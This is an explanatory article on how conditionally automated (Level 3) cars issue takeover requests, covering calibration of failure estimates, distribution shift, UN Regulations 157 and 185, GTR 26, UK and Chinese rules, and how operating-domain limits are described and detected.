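# Calibration and distribution shift in driver takeover decisions for conditionally automated vehicles

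## How a conditionally automated car hands control back

A conditionally automated car does all the driving under stated conditions, such as slow motorway traffic in good weather, and relies on a person in the driver's seat to resume driving when it cannot continue. This is Level 3 on the scale of driving automation in J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. The person is called the fallback user. The car's demand that they resume driving is called a takeover request, or a transition demand in UN Regulation 157 and UK law.

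While the system is engaged, the fallback user can read or watch a video, so a request has to come early enough for someone who has not been looking at the road to take over. The system issues some requests because of plain facts, such as the end of the motorway, and can issue others based on its estimate of how likely it is to fail in the next few seconds. Engineers can compare that estimate with recorded or simulated driving before the car goes on sale. But an estimate that was right in testing may no longer match how often the system fails once the car is driven with dirty lenses, in winter light or in unfamiliar traffic. If the estimate is too low, the car will issue the request too late or not at all.

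### Levels 2, 3 and 4

The scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation everywhere) and sorts systems by who is supposed to do what. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021), the joint edition of J3016, defines a person's role by what the design expects of them, not by what they actually do. A driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control holds the speed is therefore still the driver. The level applies to the feature in use rather than to the car, so one vehicle can offer Level 2 in the city and Level 3 on the motorway.

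At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises it throughout. Some of these systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel but still require them to watch the road. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets the approval rules for such systems, treats them as support that never replaces the driver, who always remains responsible for control. A Level 2 system may therefore overlook things it was not built to recognise, because the design relies on the driver to catch them. The regulation acknowledges that this reliance is a weakness, because the better the system works, the more the driver trusts it and the less they supervise.

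While a Level 3 feature is engaged, the human has no obligation to monitor the road or the system, but a licensed driver must always be available to resume driving, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), a glossary entry based on J3016, describes that person as qualified, able to operate the vehicle, and receptive to both takeover requests and evident vehicle failures. One such failure is a burst tyre, which the user can feel through the seat without needing a warning light.

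Level 4 needs no fallback user. The system may offer control to somebody in the driver's seat, but it must be able to bring the car to a safe stop without them whenever it cannot continue. ISO and SAE point out that a Level 3 car may also be able to pull onto a hard shoulder when one is free, but it remains Level 3 if it cannot stop safely everywhere in its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions of road, weather, traffic and speed for which its maker designed it.

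### One handover, from fault to outcome

In an example of a Level 3 handover from ISO and SAE, a car is driving itself when one of its radar sensors fails, and the system can no longer reliably detect objects in its path. We will also assume that the car is travelling at 60 km/h on a motorway and its fallback user is watching a film.

The handover begins when the system detects a limit. Here the limit is a fault in the car, but it could also be a crash scene blocking the lane, or a traffic jam clearing when the feature works only in jams.

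The system then has to determine whether this calls for a human, which depends on how much time is left. According to an interview in SAE's magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), handing over in a time-critical situation makes no sense, so the vehicle has to manage the emergency itself and turn over control afterwards. If a lorry brakes hard in front, for example, the car brakes. Takeover requests are for problems that are still some way off, so the system must anticipate them.

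The warning can be a sound, a signal on the display, a vibration, or a combination. The car keeps driving while it warns the driver, and in the radar example it also slows down. Under J3016, a Level 3 system is expected to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. Regulations also set time limits. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor interviewed by Reuters for an article in TimesLIVE, puts the minimum at six seconds and thinks drivers probably need much longer. In six seconds a car travels 100 metres at 60 km/h and about 217 metres at 130 km/h, all under the control of a system that has just reported a problem.

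The time budget runs from the takeover request until the system can no longer drive safely. The takeover time runs from the request until the person resumes control, and it must be shorter than the budget, with some margin, for the handover to work. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, measures takeover time up to the driver's first conscious input, usually a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. It does not count hands returning to the wheel, which may be little more than a reflex. An earlier analysis cited in the review covered 520 takeover cases and found study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The distribution has a long tail of slow responses, so a budget based on the mean would run out before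 a fair number of drivers had resumed control. A very long budget has a drawback too, since drivers can mistake a request that comes long before any visible problem for a false alarm.

If the fallback user responds, they become the driver. If nobody responds, the car carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually slowing to a stop. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which went on sale in Germany in 2022, slowed down and pulled over to the side of the road, according to Digital Trends' *Mercedes Drive Pilot Test Drive*. Other designs stop in the lane. J3016 also allows for a fault that disables the driving system altogether, in which case a separate function of the vehicle brings it to a controlled stop along its existing path. A late request can still be dangerous despite these measures, because a car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

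### Fixed rules and estimates

One way a system can decide to issue a takeover request is by applying a fixed rule, such as issuing one when the motorway exit is 1 km away. At 60 km/h that gives the fallback user a minute, and at 130 km/h about 28 seconds. The rule needs a map, the car's position and a distance that an engineer chose, and it doesn't assess how well the car is handling the drive. Drive Pilot had a rule of this kind for emergency vehicles. Digital Trends reported that it requested a takeover when it detected one, because it couldn't distinguish an ambulance trying to pass from a police car signalling it to stop.

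Rules don't cover situations that nobody anticipated. Low sun, spray from a lorry and worn lane markings may all lie inside the ODD, and a car may cope with each of them separately but fail when they occur together. For such cases, a system can estimate its failure probability, the chance that it will fail to handle the driving at some point within a stated time if it carries on, and issue a request when the estimate passes a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 1% for the next 20 seconds, and the estimate rises from 0.1% to 0.4% and then to 1.2% as the sun drops and the markings fade, the system issues the request at 1.2%. The window has to be longer than the time budget, because a forecast of failure within two seconds leaves the fallback user too little time to take over.

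Only the estimate depends directly on calibration. A fixed rule can still go wrong because a map is outdated or a thermometer reads high, but these are factual errors that engineers can look for one at a time. Some rules depend on calibration indirectly. A rule about emergency vehicles, for example, needs a detector that recognises them, and such detectors commonly produce a score that software converts into a yes or a no, so errors in the score carry over to the rule.

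### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated system estimates a 1% probability of failure at each of 10,000 moments, about 100 of those moments will lead to a failure within the stated time (the figures here and below are illustrative). If 300 do, the system is overconfident about its driving, and a takeover threshold set at 1% lets the car continue until the real risk is 3%. If only 20 do, the system overestimates its risk and makes unnecessary takeover requests, and a driver who has answered several of these may respond more slowly to the next one.

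To be useful, an estimate has to tell risky moments from safe ones as well as be well calibrated. If one moment in a thousand leads to a failure, a system that reports 0.1% at every moment is perfectly calibrated but will never reach its threshold. Calibration still matters because someone chose the threshold as an acceptable level of risk, and a threshold of 1% matches that level only if about 1% of the moments rated 1% lead to a failure.

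### Three kinds of distribution shift

Engineers measure calibration on validation data, the recorded or simulated driving they use to check the system and its threshold before release. The result applies only to that driving. Distribution shift is any difference between the validation data and the conditions the car meets in use, including changes in the car's own hardware, and some of it is certain to occur. Even for Level 2 systems, UNECE defines detection range to allow for the deterioration of sensing components through age and use.

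In covariate shift the inputs change, but the same input still carries the same risk. Suppose that a system reports a 1% risk both for certain moments on dry roads, where the true risk is 0.5%, and for certain moments in heavy spray, where it is 3%. In the validation data four-fifths of these moments are dry, so the average risk is exactly 1% and the system passes. If the car is then sold in a wetter region, where three-fifths of these moments involve spray, the average risk doubles to 2% while the system still reports 1%. Neither dry roads nor spray became more dangerous, but the two errors no longer cancel out. An estimate that was correct for dry roads and spray separately would have stayed correct in the new region.

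In label shift, failures become more or less frequent, but the scenes that end in failure look the same as before, and so do the uneventful ones. For example, a system that fails almost whenever it meets debris in its lane might be used on a motorway where lorries shed debris three times as often as on the validation routes. A dark speck far ahead that once warranted a failure estimate of 1% now warrants about 3%, and the other low estimates are too small by roughly the same factor. Because the error is so regular, label shift is comparatively easy to correct if the new failure rate is known.

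Under concept shift, the same input carries a different risk, and no single factor corrects the risk estimates. A gap of 15 metres to the car in front may be unremarkable where drivers respect it, but where drivers habitually squeeze into such gaps, an identical camera image often comes just before a sharp cut-in. The system cannot distinguish the two situations from the image because they differ in what people do next.

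Real changes seldom fit only one type of shift. A film of dirt on a camera lens makes the images duller, which is covariate shift if validation included plenty of dull images and the dullness captures everything about the dirt that affects risk. But the dirt may also hide a motorcycle that a clean lens would have shown on an equally dull day. Two similar images then carry different risks, which is concept shift.

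### The market in late 2026

Mercedes-Benz and BMW withdrew their first Level 3 systems in 2026. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class and EQS, and Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that the company cited lukewarm demand and high production costs. Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* adds that Mercedes had ended its contract with Luminar, which supplied the system's lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). In March, BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026) reported that BMW's development chief, Joachim Post, said demand was too weak to earn a profit. BMW's Level 3 option cost €5,110 in Germany, against €1,450 for the supervised Level 2 system in its iX3. Stellantis had already shelved its programme in 2025, which S&P Global's analysts attribute to cost,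 the complexity of validation and limited consumer interest. They conclude that the early systems worked technically but failed commercially, though they also list regular deactivation among customers' disappointments.

Ford plans an eyes-off system for affordable electric models from 2028, General Motors and Honda have also announced plans, and China's government approved a Level 3 car for the first time in December 2025, according to the Reuters article in TimesLIVE. The article also cites a McKinsey survey that estimates the cost of developing a motorway Level 3 system at up to $1.5 billion, roughly double that of a Level 2 system that also works in cities. Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, reports that BMW is continuing to develop its system. Perez, in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*, reports that Mercedes will skip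 Level 3 in favour of a Level 4 system some time after 2030, whereas Auto.cz describes continuing work on a new Level 3 version, without a firm date, that would run at up to 130 km/h and in more kinds of weather. A car that keeps driving in the rain cannot rely on a rule that ends automation as soon as it rains, so more of its takeover requests would probably have to depend on an estimate.

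## What regulations require of takeover requests and driver monitoring

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets rules, many of them in seconds and metres, for how a car with an automated lane keeping system hands control back to the driver. Such a system keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed for long periods without driver input. It may operate only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, which in practice means motorways. According to United Nations treaty records, 57 parties apply the regulation, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not China or the United States.

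A national authority approves each type of vehicle rather than each car. The manufacturer submits a documentation package and a representative vehicle. A testing body called a technical service then inspects the safety approach and runs track and road tests, after which the authority grants or refuses approval. For many requirements, the regulation doesn't specify a test result, so the manufacturer has to convince the technical service that its design is adequate.

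UN R157 took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h. The 01 series of amendments, in force since 4 January 2023, raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules on lane changes. WP.29, the UNECE forum that adopts vehicle regulations, has since adopted four supplements to that series. According to the summaries on the regulatory tracking site GlobalAutoRegs (*UN R157*, 2022), the supplements cover data flags, references to other regulations, electromagnetic interference, the system's status after an engine start, and lane changes. None of the summaries mentions a change to the handover times or the driver checks, so the figures in the 01 series appear to still apply.

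### When the request must start

The system must recognise every situation in which it needs to hand back control, and the manufacturer must declare the types of situation involved. The required timing of the takeover request depends on whether the cause is a planned event, an unplanned event or a failure.

A planned event is one the system knows about in advance, such as the exit where the route leaves the motorway. The request has to come early enough that, if nobody responds, the minimal risk manoeuvre brings the car to a standstill before the event. The rule gives no distance, but one can be calculated from other figures in the regulation. After the request, the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds before starting the manoeuvre, and should then brake at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h it covers 361 metres during the wait and another 163 metres while braking, so the request has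 to come at least 524 metres before the exit. At 60 km/h the distance is 201 metres. Both figures assume the car holds its speed until the manoeuvre begins, and gentler braking would lengthen them.

Unplanned events are very likely to happen at some point, but the system cannot know about them in advance. The regulation's examples are roadworks, bad weather, approaching emergency vehicles, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. The system must start the takeover request as soon as it detects such an event. It must do the same when it detects any failure that affects its ability to meet the regulation, such as the broken radar in the earlier example.

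A request must also leave enough time for a safe transition, which is hard to guarantee when the car has only just detected the hazard. A system approved for 130 km/h needs a forward detection range of at least 150 metres, which the car covers in about 4 seconds at that speed. At 60 km/h the minimum is 46 metres, or less than 3 seconds. A car with minimum-range sensors that detects a fallen load at the limit of that range will reach it long before 10 seconds have passed.

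The system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane without help, at any permitted operating speed. If a collision is imminent, which the regulation defines as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid, the car brakes as hard as necessary or swerves, and the system continues to operate afterwards. Sensors with only the minimum required range cannot give a ten-second warning of an obstacle, so that warning has to come from another source, such as a map, a traffic message or a prediction.

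"Upon detection" is clear when the system finds a failed sensor, but less clear when it estimates a probability of failure, because a gradually rising estimate has no obvious point at which the system has detected an event. A manufacturer that relied on such an estimate would presumably declare high estimated risk as one of its types of situation and choose the threshold that triggers a request. The regulation's rules on starting a request contain no such threshold and no method for choosing one.

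### From the request to a standstill

The takeover request must combine a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and include a picture of hands on a steering wheel. The car's own displays must immediately stop showing films, games and anything else unrelated to driving, but this requirement doesn't cover phones or books. Within 4 seconds, the system must escalate the warning and include a vibration or another signal the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary. The warning must stay at that level until the request ends.

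Meanwhile, the system keeps driving. It may slow the car but may not stop it unless the situation requires it, for example because a vehicle blocks the lane. Below 20 km/h, a braking jolt meant to rouse the driver may also stop the car.

If the fallback user doesn't respond, the minimal risk manoeuvre may start no earlier than 10 seconds after the takeover request. The 01 series more than doubled the permitted speed but kept the original 10-second minimum, so the distance a car can travel during the wait rose from 167 to 361 metres. Ten seconds is well above the mean takeover time that Liang and colleagues cite, but only about half the average in the study with the slowest takeovers.

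The regulation sets no latest time for the manoeuvre to begin. For a planned event, the deadline follows from the duty to stop before it. For an unplanned event, a manufacturer can let the request run for longer than 10 seconds if the system can still drive safely. The 10-second figure therefore protects the fallback user from a system that starts the manoeuvre too early, but it doesn't guarantee that the system can keep driving safely for that long.

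The manoeuvre may start immediately after a severe failure. A severe vehicle failure is one that would also hamper a human driver, such as a loss of braking or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. A severe failure of the driving system is a very improbable fault in an essential component, such as an electronic control unit, that affects safe operation. The loss of one sensor counts only if something else affects safe operation at the same time. A car with only a broken radar would normally have to issue a takeover request and wait the full ten seconds before starting the manoeuvre, so its remaining sensors must be good enough for it to keep driving until then. Manufacturers must declare which severe failures trigger an immediate manoeuvre.

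During the manoeuvre, the system should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder for very short periods as a warning the driver can feel, or after a severe failure. The car must stop where the system estimates the risk is lowest. A system approved for speeds above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, normally after the first 3 seconds, so it may stop on the hard shoulder. A slower system that cannot change lanes stops in its own lane with the hazard lights on. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, and the driver cannot reactivate it until the next engine start.

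A request ends only when the driver deactivates the system or the minimal risk manoeuvre begins. The driver can deactivate the system with the off switch, by steering, or by using a pedal while holding the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel in response to the request also deactivates it, provided the system confirms that the driver is attentive. The driver counts as attentive if they do any one of the following: look mainly at the road ahead, look at the mirrors, or turn their head towards the driving task. Liang and colleagues' measure of takeover time does not count hands returning to the wheel, so a request can end under the regulation before the takeover time they measure would end.

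When the system turns off, the car may not automatically switch to a driver-assistance function that keeps steering or controlling speed. A steering aid may fade out gradually to help the driver readjust, and emergency functions such as automatic braking stay active, but the driver otherwise does all the driving.

Suppose that spray from a lorry raises the estimated failure probability to 1.2%, above the threshold for a takeover request, and that two seconds later the lorry turns off and the estimate falls to 0.2%. The request has to continue, because an improvement in conditions is not among the things that end it. Every brief rise above the threshold therefore leads to a complete handover or, if the driver does not respond, a stop. A manufacturer could smooth the estimate or require it to stay high for a second before issuing a request, but the warning would then come later when the danger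 is real.

### The driver availability test

The system must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also check that the driver is available, meaning able to respond and in a suitable position. Availability is a lower standard than the attentiveness that ends a takeover request, since a driver watching a film can be available without being attentive to the road.

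The system must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs have separately indicated availability within the last 30 seconds. The regulation's examples are use of a control that only the driver can reach, blinking, eye closure, and deliberate movement of the head or body. Requiring two signs makes the system less likely to mistake a sleeping driver for an awake one because of a single misleading signal. If the system can no longer monitor two signs, such as when sunglasses hide the eyes, it must respond as it would to an unavailable driver.

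The system must then warn the driver immediately. If the warning continues for 15 seconds without an appropriate response, the system must issue a takeover request. Manufacturers may choose shorter periods, and the system may judge the driver unavailable at any time.

The table shows how these limits add up for a driver who loses consciousness just after giving both signs. It assumes that the car holds 130 km/h, uses the full time allowed for each check and starts the manoeuvre at the earliest permitted moment. The distances are illustrative calculations.

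| Time since the last signs | What happens | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | The system judges the driver unavailable and gives a warning | 1,083 m |
| 45 s | The takeover request starts | 1,625 m |
| 49 s | The request escalates, with a signal the driver can feel | 1,769 m |
| 55 s | The minimal risk manoeuvre starts | 1,986 m |
| 64 s | The car stops, after braking at 4 m/s² | 2,149 m |

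A delay in detecting that the driver has lost consciousness is usually harmless, because the car can keep driving normally unless something else goes wrong. But if the failure estimate crosses its threshold 20 seconds after the driver lost consciousness, the system issues a takeover request to a driver it still counts as available, and the car has to manage both the wait and the stop alone. A system could respond by issuing the request at a lower failure probability when it has not recently detected signs that the driver is available, but the regulation does not require it to consider the two together.

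The manufacturer must justify its choice of signs and time intervals with documented evidence and demonstrate to the technical service that the car can detect an available driver. The availability rules set no maximum error rate for the cameras and other sensors used for this detection.

### What Regulation 157 requires of the estimate

The body of Regulation 157 (paragraphs 1 to 15) does not require a system to calculate a confidence score or a failure probability. It also does not require anyone to measure calibration, or to show that a threshold chosen on validation data still works when conditions change. This finding does not cover the annexes, which include the rules for the safety audit and the tests.

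The automated driving system must continuously check itself for failures and confirm its performance, for instance by having detected an object at or beyond the declared detection range since the car was started. It must also have strategies for environmental conditions that shorten that range, such as slowing down or returning control to the driver. The manufacturer must provide evidence that wear and ageing will not reduce sensor performance below the required minimum over the system's lifetime.

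These requirements all concern the sensors' detection range. A worn camera could still detect a car at 150 metres, and so pass, even though the software that estimates the probability of failure from its images had begun to underestimate the risk. The duty to account for ageing covers only part of the problem of distribution shift, because it applies to the sensors and not to the software that interprets their data.

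The regulation's broad safety duties might also apply to calibration. An active system must be free of unreasonable risk and avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Where the text gives no specific performance figure, the system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. A technical service could reasonably ask how a manufacturer knows that its takeover requests come early enough to satisfy these duties, and a calibration study would be one answer. But the technical service would decide what to ask and what standard the answer must meet.

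The mandatory data recorder does not have to store enough to check whether estimates are calibrated. It must log each takeover request with its reason, such as a planned event, an unplanned event, an unavailable driver or a system failure, along with the time to within a second and the software version. The required data do not include the value of any estimate, and they cover only occurrences such as requests, emergency manoeuvres and collisions. To check calibration, an engineer would also need records of the uneventful moments that received the same estimates. Manufacturers may record more than the minimum.

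### UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

On 24 June 2026 WP.29 adopted UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26), which cover automated driving far beyond motorway lane keeping. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, but they also apply to features that depend on a fallback user. Regulation 185, like Regulation 157, falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise one another's approvals, while GTR 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States.

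Regulation 185 will be adopted and enter into force on or about 30 January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object. The United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so in a notice dated 30 July 2026. For now the regulation is legally still a draft, despite the vote in June. François Guichard, secretary of the UNECE working party that prepared the texts, also gave January 2027 in an AFP report published by CTV News as *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* had put the date about a month away.

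GTR 26 has no comparable date. According to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, the vote establishes the regulation, and each member of the 1998 agreement is then expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it into national law. A member that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing. NHTSA is separately updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is accepting comments until July 2027.

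#### A safety case instead of fixed limits

The new texts rely much less on numbers. Japan's representative, who presented the drafts in March, said they rest more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. The evidence must come from simulation, track tests and driving on real roads.

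Under Regulation 157, an assessor can check the ten-second wait after a takeover request with a stopwatch. With a safety case, the manufacturer would instead argue that the time its system allows is sufficient for its own users, speeds and roads, and the assessor would have to judge that argument. A safety case could suit an estimate-based system better, because if the argument depends on a well-calibrated failure estimate, the assessor can ask for evidence of the calibration, including evidence from driving in winter or with dirty lenses.

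It is less certain whether assessors will ask about calibration. The published summaries of the two texts mention no duty to calibrate a failure estimate or report a confidence score, but they are only a few lines long, so the full texts may include one. A proposed change to the draft guidance gives some reason to doubt that assessors will ask. The guidance has to explain what counts as "sufficient" testing of a system's fallback response. In April the European Commission proposed a simpler explanation that encourages manufacturers to justify their choice and number of test scenarios. The proposal removed references to the number of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026).

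Tests for rare failures need large samples. To use illustrative figures again, suppose a system rates each of 100 test moments at a 1% risk of failure. If that estimate were perfectly calibrated, the test would produce no failures about 37% of the time. If the real risk were 3%, it would still produce none about 5% of the time. A test this small with no failures would therefore be weak evidence that the estimate was right. Manufacturers can still present a statistical argument if the guidance doesn't prompt them to, but a manufacturer that preferred to offer a persuasive description of its scenarios instead could more easily do so. WP.29 may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

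#### Checking that the user is ready

In the new texts, an ADSF-1 is a feature that needs a fallback user to resume control when asked, and an ADSF-2 is a feature designed to work without one. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, an ADSF-1 system must verify that the user is ready before it transfers control. If no user is available or the user fails to respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition, a safe and controlled state that corresponds to the end of a minimal risk manoeuvre.

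Before the handover the user has to be "suitably engaged", which includes looking at the driving task relevant area. The drafters changed "a" relevant area to "the" relevant area shortly before the vote. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would define the area as a set of zones: the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. Depending on the feature and the situation, the user might need to have looked at only one zone or at several. Someone taking over to leave the motorway would presumably need to check the mirrors as well as the road ahead.

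A May proposal for the GTR, recorded in another GlobalAutoRegs *ADS* (2026) entry, still included some numbers. One of the annex tables listed a deceleration of 4 m/s² next to fallback to a mitigated risk condition, the same value as in Regulation 157.

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have submitted amendments to tighten the wording of the user provisions for a meeting in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They note that the adopted text does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins. This is a serious omission because both the time budget and the takeover time start at that moment. Their proposal would treat an advance notice, such as a message that control will soon return to the user, as coming before the handover rather than starting it.

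Other amendments in the series would bring the text closer to Regulation 157. The car would have to escalate its warnings if the user does not re-engage as expected, and stop any activities it provides, such as films, when the handover begins. If time runs out before the user is suitably engaged, the car would have to abandon the handover and go to a mitigated risk condition. It would have to go straight to that condition if there was too little time for a handover.

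That last change would give the failure estimate more weight, because a system would have to forecast how long it can continue to drive as well as whether it might fail. If it overestimated that time, it would begin a handover when it should have stopped instead. The proposals would also require better evidence from the user. Under one, contact with the steering wheel would no longer be the test. The user would instead have to be in a physical position to operate the controls and have shown an appropriate response to the transfer of control.

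The United Kingdom has raised a more basic problem for assessors: some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and some assessment provisions correspond to no requirement. Until WP.29 or its working groups resolve this, two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree about what it has to prove.

Manufacturers of motorway systems may be able to choose between Regulation 157 and the new regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) summarises a proposed supplement that would exempt a lane keeping system from Regulation 157 if it already has approval under the new regulation. The ten-second wait, the two signs of availability and the other limits in Regulation 157 would then not apply to it directly, and the manufacturer would have to justify its own choices in the safety case.

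### China and the United Kingdom

China's national standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, comes into force in July 2027 and requires Level 3 systems to monitor the fallback user's ability to take over. This duty to monitor the user is separate from any duty to verify the car's estimate of its own failure. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China supported GTR 26, and its representative told UNECE's working party in January 2026 that the corresponding national regulation builds on the GTR draft with additional and more detailed provisions.

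In the United Kingdom, section 7 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets requirements for transition demands. The fallback user, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, must be able to perceive the demand and must have enough time to prepare and take control while the car continues to drive safely and legally. If they do not take over by the end of that period, the car must be able to deal with the situation safely. Section 7 does not specify how many seconds the period must last or how the car should decide that a demand is necessary, so it does not require a confidence score or calibration.

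Because the United Kingdom also applies Regulation 157, a lane keeping system approved under it could wait the required ten seconds after a takeover request and still not meet the Act's requirements if its users typically needed fifteen. The manufacturer would then have to make the system issue requests earlier, which would require the system to predict its own failures further ahead.

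## Defining the operating conditions and detecting when they end

The most predictable takeover requests come at the edge of the operational design domain (ODD). To detect that edge, a system needs a description of its operating conditions that software can check. An approval authority also needs a description it can read.

Under J3016, an ODD can belong to a whole system or to one feature of it. DGITM's *ODD description elements* (2022), from the French transport ministry, quotes the examples in the standard's definition: restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. On a motorway, for example, there must be a central barrier and no pedestrians. The list is open, so a manufacturer can add any other condition. UN Regulation 157 has a similar definition that adds infrastructure and speed range, but a manufacturer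 may not choose a wider ODD than the regulation allows.

The definition of an operational design domain (ODD) concerns the conditions the manufacturer designed the system for. It doesn't require anyone to have tested the system in all of them. Technical capability is also only one influence on which conditions the manufacturer chooses. AVSC (2020), an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, lists the use case and the business model among the many factors manufacturers use to define the ODD.

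### Attribute lists

"Motorways in good weather" is too vague a description for software, which needs a threshold for how much rain counts as bad weather. Standards bodies have responded with taxonomies that break operating conditions down into attributes with stated possible values.

The British standards body BSI published an early taxonomy of operational design domain (ODD) attributes in 2020 as part of a government-sponsored programme. BSI's *PAS 1883* treats defining the ODD as an essential step in the safety case. It sorts attributes into scenery (the road and its surroundings), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements such as other traffic. ISO (2023) built on it in ISO 34503, an international standard that sets requirements for the hierarchy of attributes and the format of an ODD description. The standard applies mainly to Levels 3 and 4, because a Level 5 system has no limits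 to describe. BSI then revised its own document as a guide to the ISO standard. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) explains the grammar of a description, gives more examples, and adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users.

The hierarchy lets an engineer work down from a broad heading to a measurable quantity, such as from environmental conditions to weather to rainfall in millimetres per hour. For example, a description might permit motorways with a central barrier, daylight, rainfall up to 2 mm per hour, visibility of at least 150 metres and speeds up to 130 km/h. It would also need a rule for conditions it doesn't mention. If it omits hail, for instance, one reader could assume that hail is permitted and another that it is excluded.

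The limit for one attribute can also depend on the value of another. A car that needs 150 metres of visibility at 130 km/h needs much less at 60 km/h, so a single visibility limit would be too strict at low speed or too lax at high speed. In April 2026 WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, proposed that the guidance for the new UN rules refer to dependencies between attributes "and their respective values", according to GlobalAutoRegs.

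### The description required by GTR 26

The draft of GTR 26 required manufacturers to describe the ODD under headings much like those in the standards. Sidley lists geographic limits, road type, road condition and speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users and traffic. The rules don't include a common taxonomy, so two manufacturers could cover all of these and still mean different amounts of rain by "light rain".

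UNECE's working group took up that omission in May 2026, when it listed "ODD description taxonomy" among the subjects that the first versions of GTR 26 and Regulation 185 do not address, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A later version of the list, in UNECE's *ADS IWG activities for 2026 and beyond*, calls the item "consistent Operational Design Domain description", which may be less ambitious, since manufacturers could use a consistent format without agreeing on every attribute. By September, ODD description was on the work programme of a successor group, which is due to meet first in The Hague in December 2026. Under its proposed terms of reference, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the group would decide by consensus and deliver draft amendments by January 2029.

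The group can build on existing work. TRB's *ADS Standards Hot Topics*, the programme of a session at the US Transportation Research Board, lists SAE J3259 and ISO 34503 among the main efforts, alongside the AVSC and BSI documents. It also includes the question of why so many ODD standards have appeared. Agreement on one standard would make it easier for an authority to compare two cars, but would not show whether either car can detect the limits in its description.

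### Drive Pilot's operating conditions

Drive Pilot originally worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways, according to S&P Global. Mercedes-Benz later raised the limit in Germany to 95 km/h. S&P Global attributes the narrow limits of this and similar systems to the manufacturer's liability while a Level 3 feature is active. The geographic limits were also partly legal, because a country has to bring Regulation 157 into its national law before drivers can use such a system there. Few countries have done so, according to S&P Global, which names only Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic as examples.

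In the United States, Mercedes offered the system in California and Nevada. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved it in June 2023 for highways in specified parts of the state, in daylight and at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). The permit excluded city streets, roadworks, flooded roads, heavy rain, heavy fog and any other weather found to impair the system's performance.

Level 3 cars of this generation carried lidar, radar, cameras and powerful computers, and used weather data from outside the car. Drive Pilot also had a high-definition map and a moisture sensor in a wheel arch. The table pairs Drive Pilot's limits with data the car could use to check them. These pairings are engineering inferences from the equipment, not Mercedes's account of its software.

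| Limit | Data that could check it | How the check could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h, later 95 km/h, in Germany; 40 mph in California | Wheel-speed sensors | The car stays below the limit while the traffic around it speeds up |
| Approved motorways or highways | Map and satellite position | The map is out of date, or the position is wrong near a parallel road |
| Daylight (California) | Clock, position and a light sensor | A storm makes it dark at midday |
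| No heavy rain or fog | Rain sensor, cameras, lidar and weather data | A regional weather report misses a local shower |
| No flooded roads (California) | Moisture sensor and cameras | The wheels reach the water before the moisture sensor detects it |
| No roadworks (California) | Map, traffic messages and cameras | The roadworks began that morning |

Speed differs from the other limits because the car controls it. The system can always keep to 60 km/h, but at that speed the car becomes an obstacle once a traffic jam clears and other vehicles accelerate to 120 km/h. Detecting the end of the jam therefore matters more than monitoring the car's own speed.

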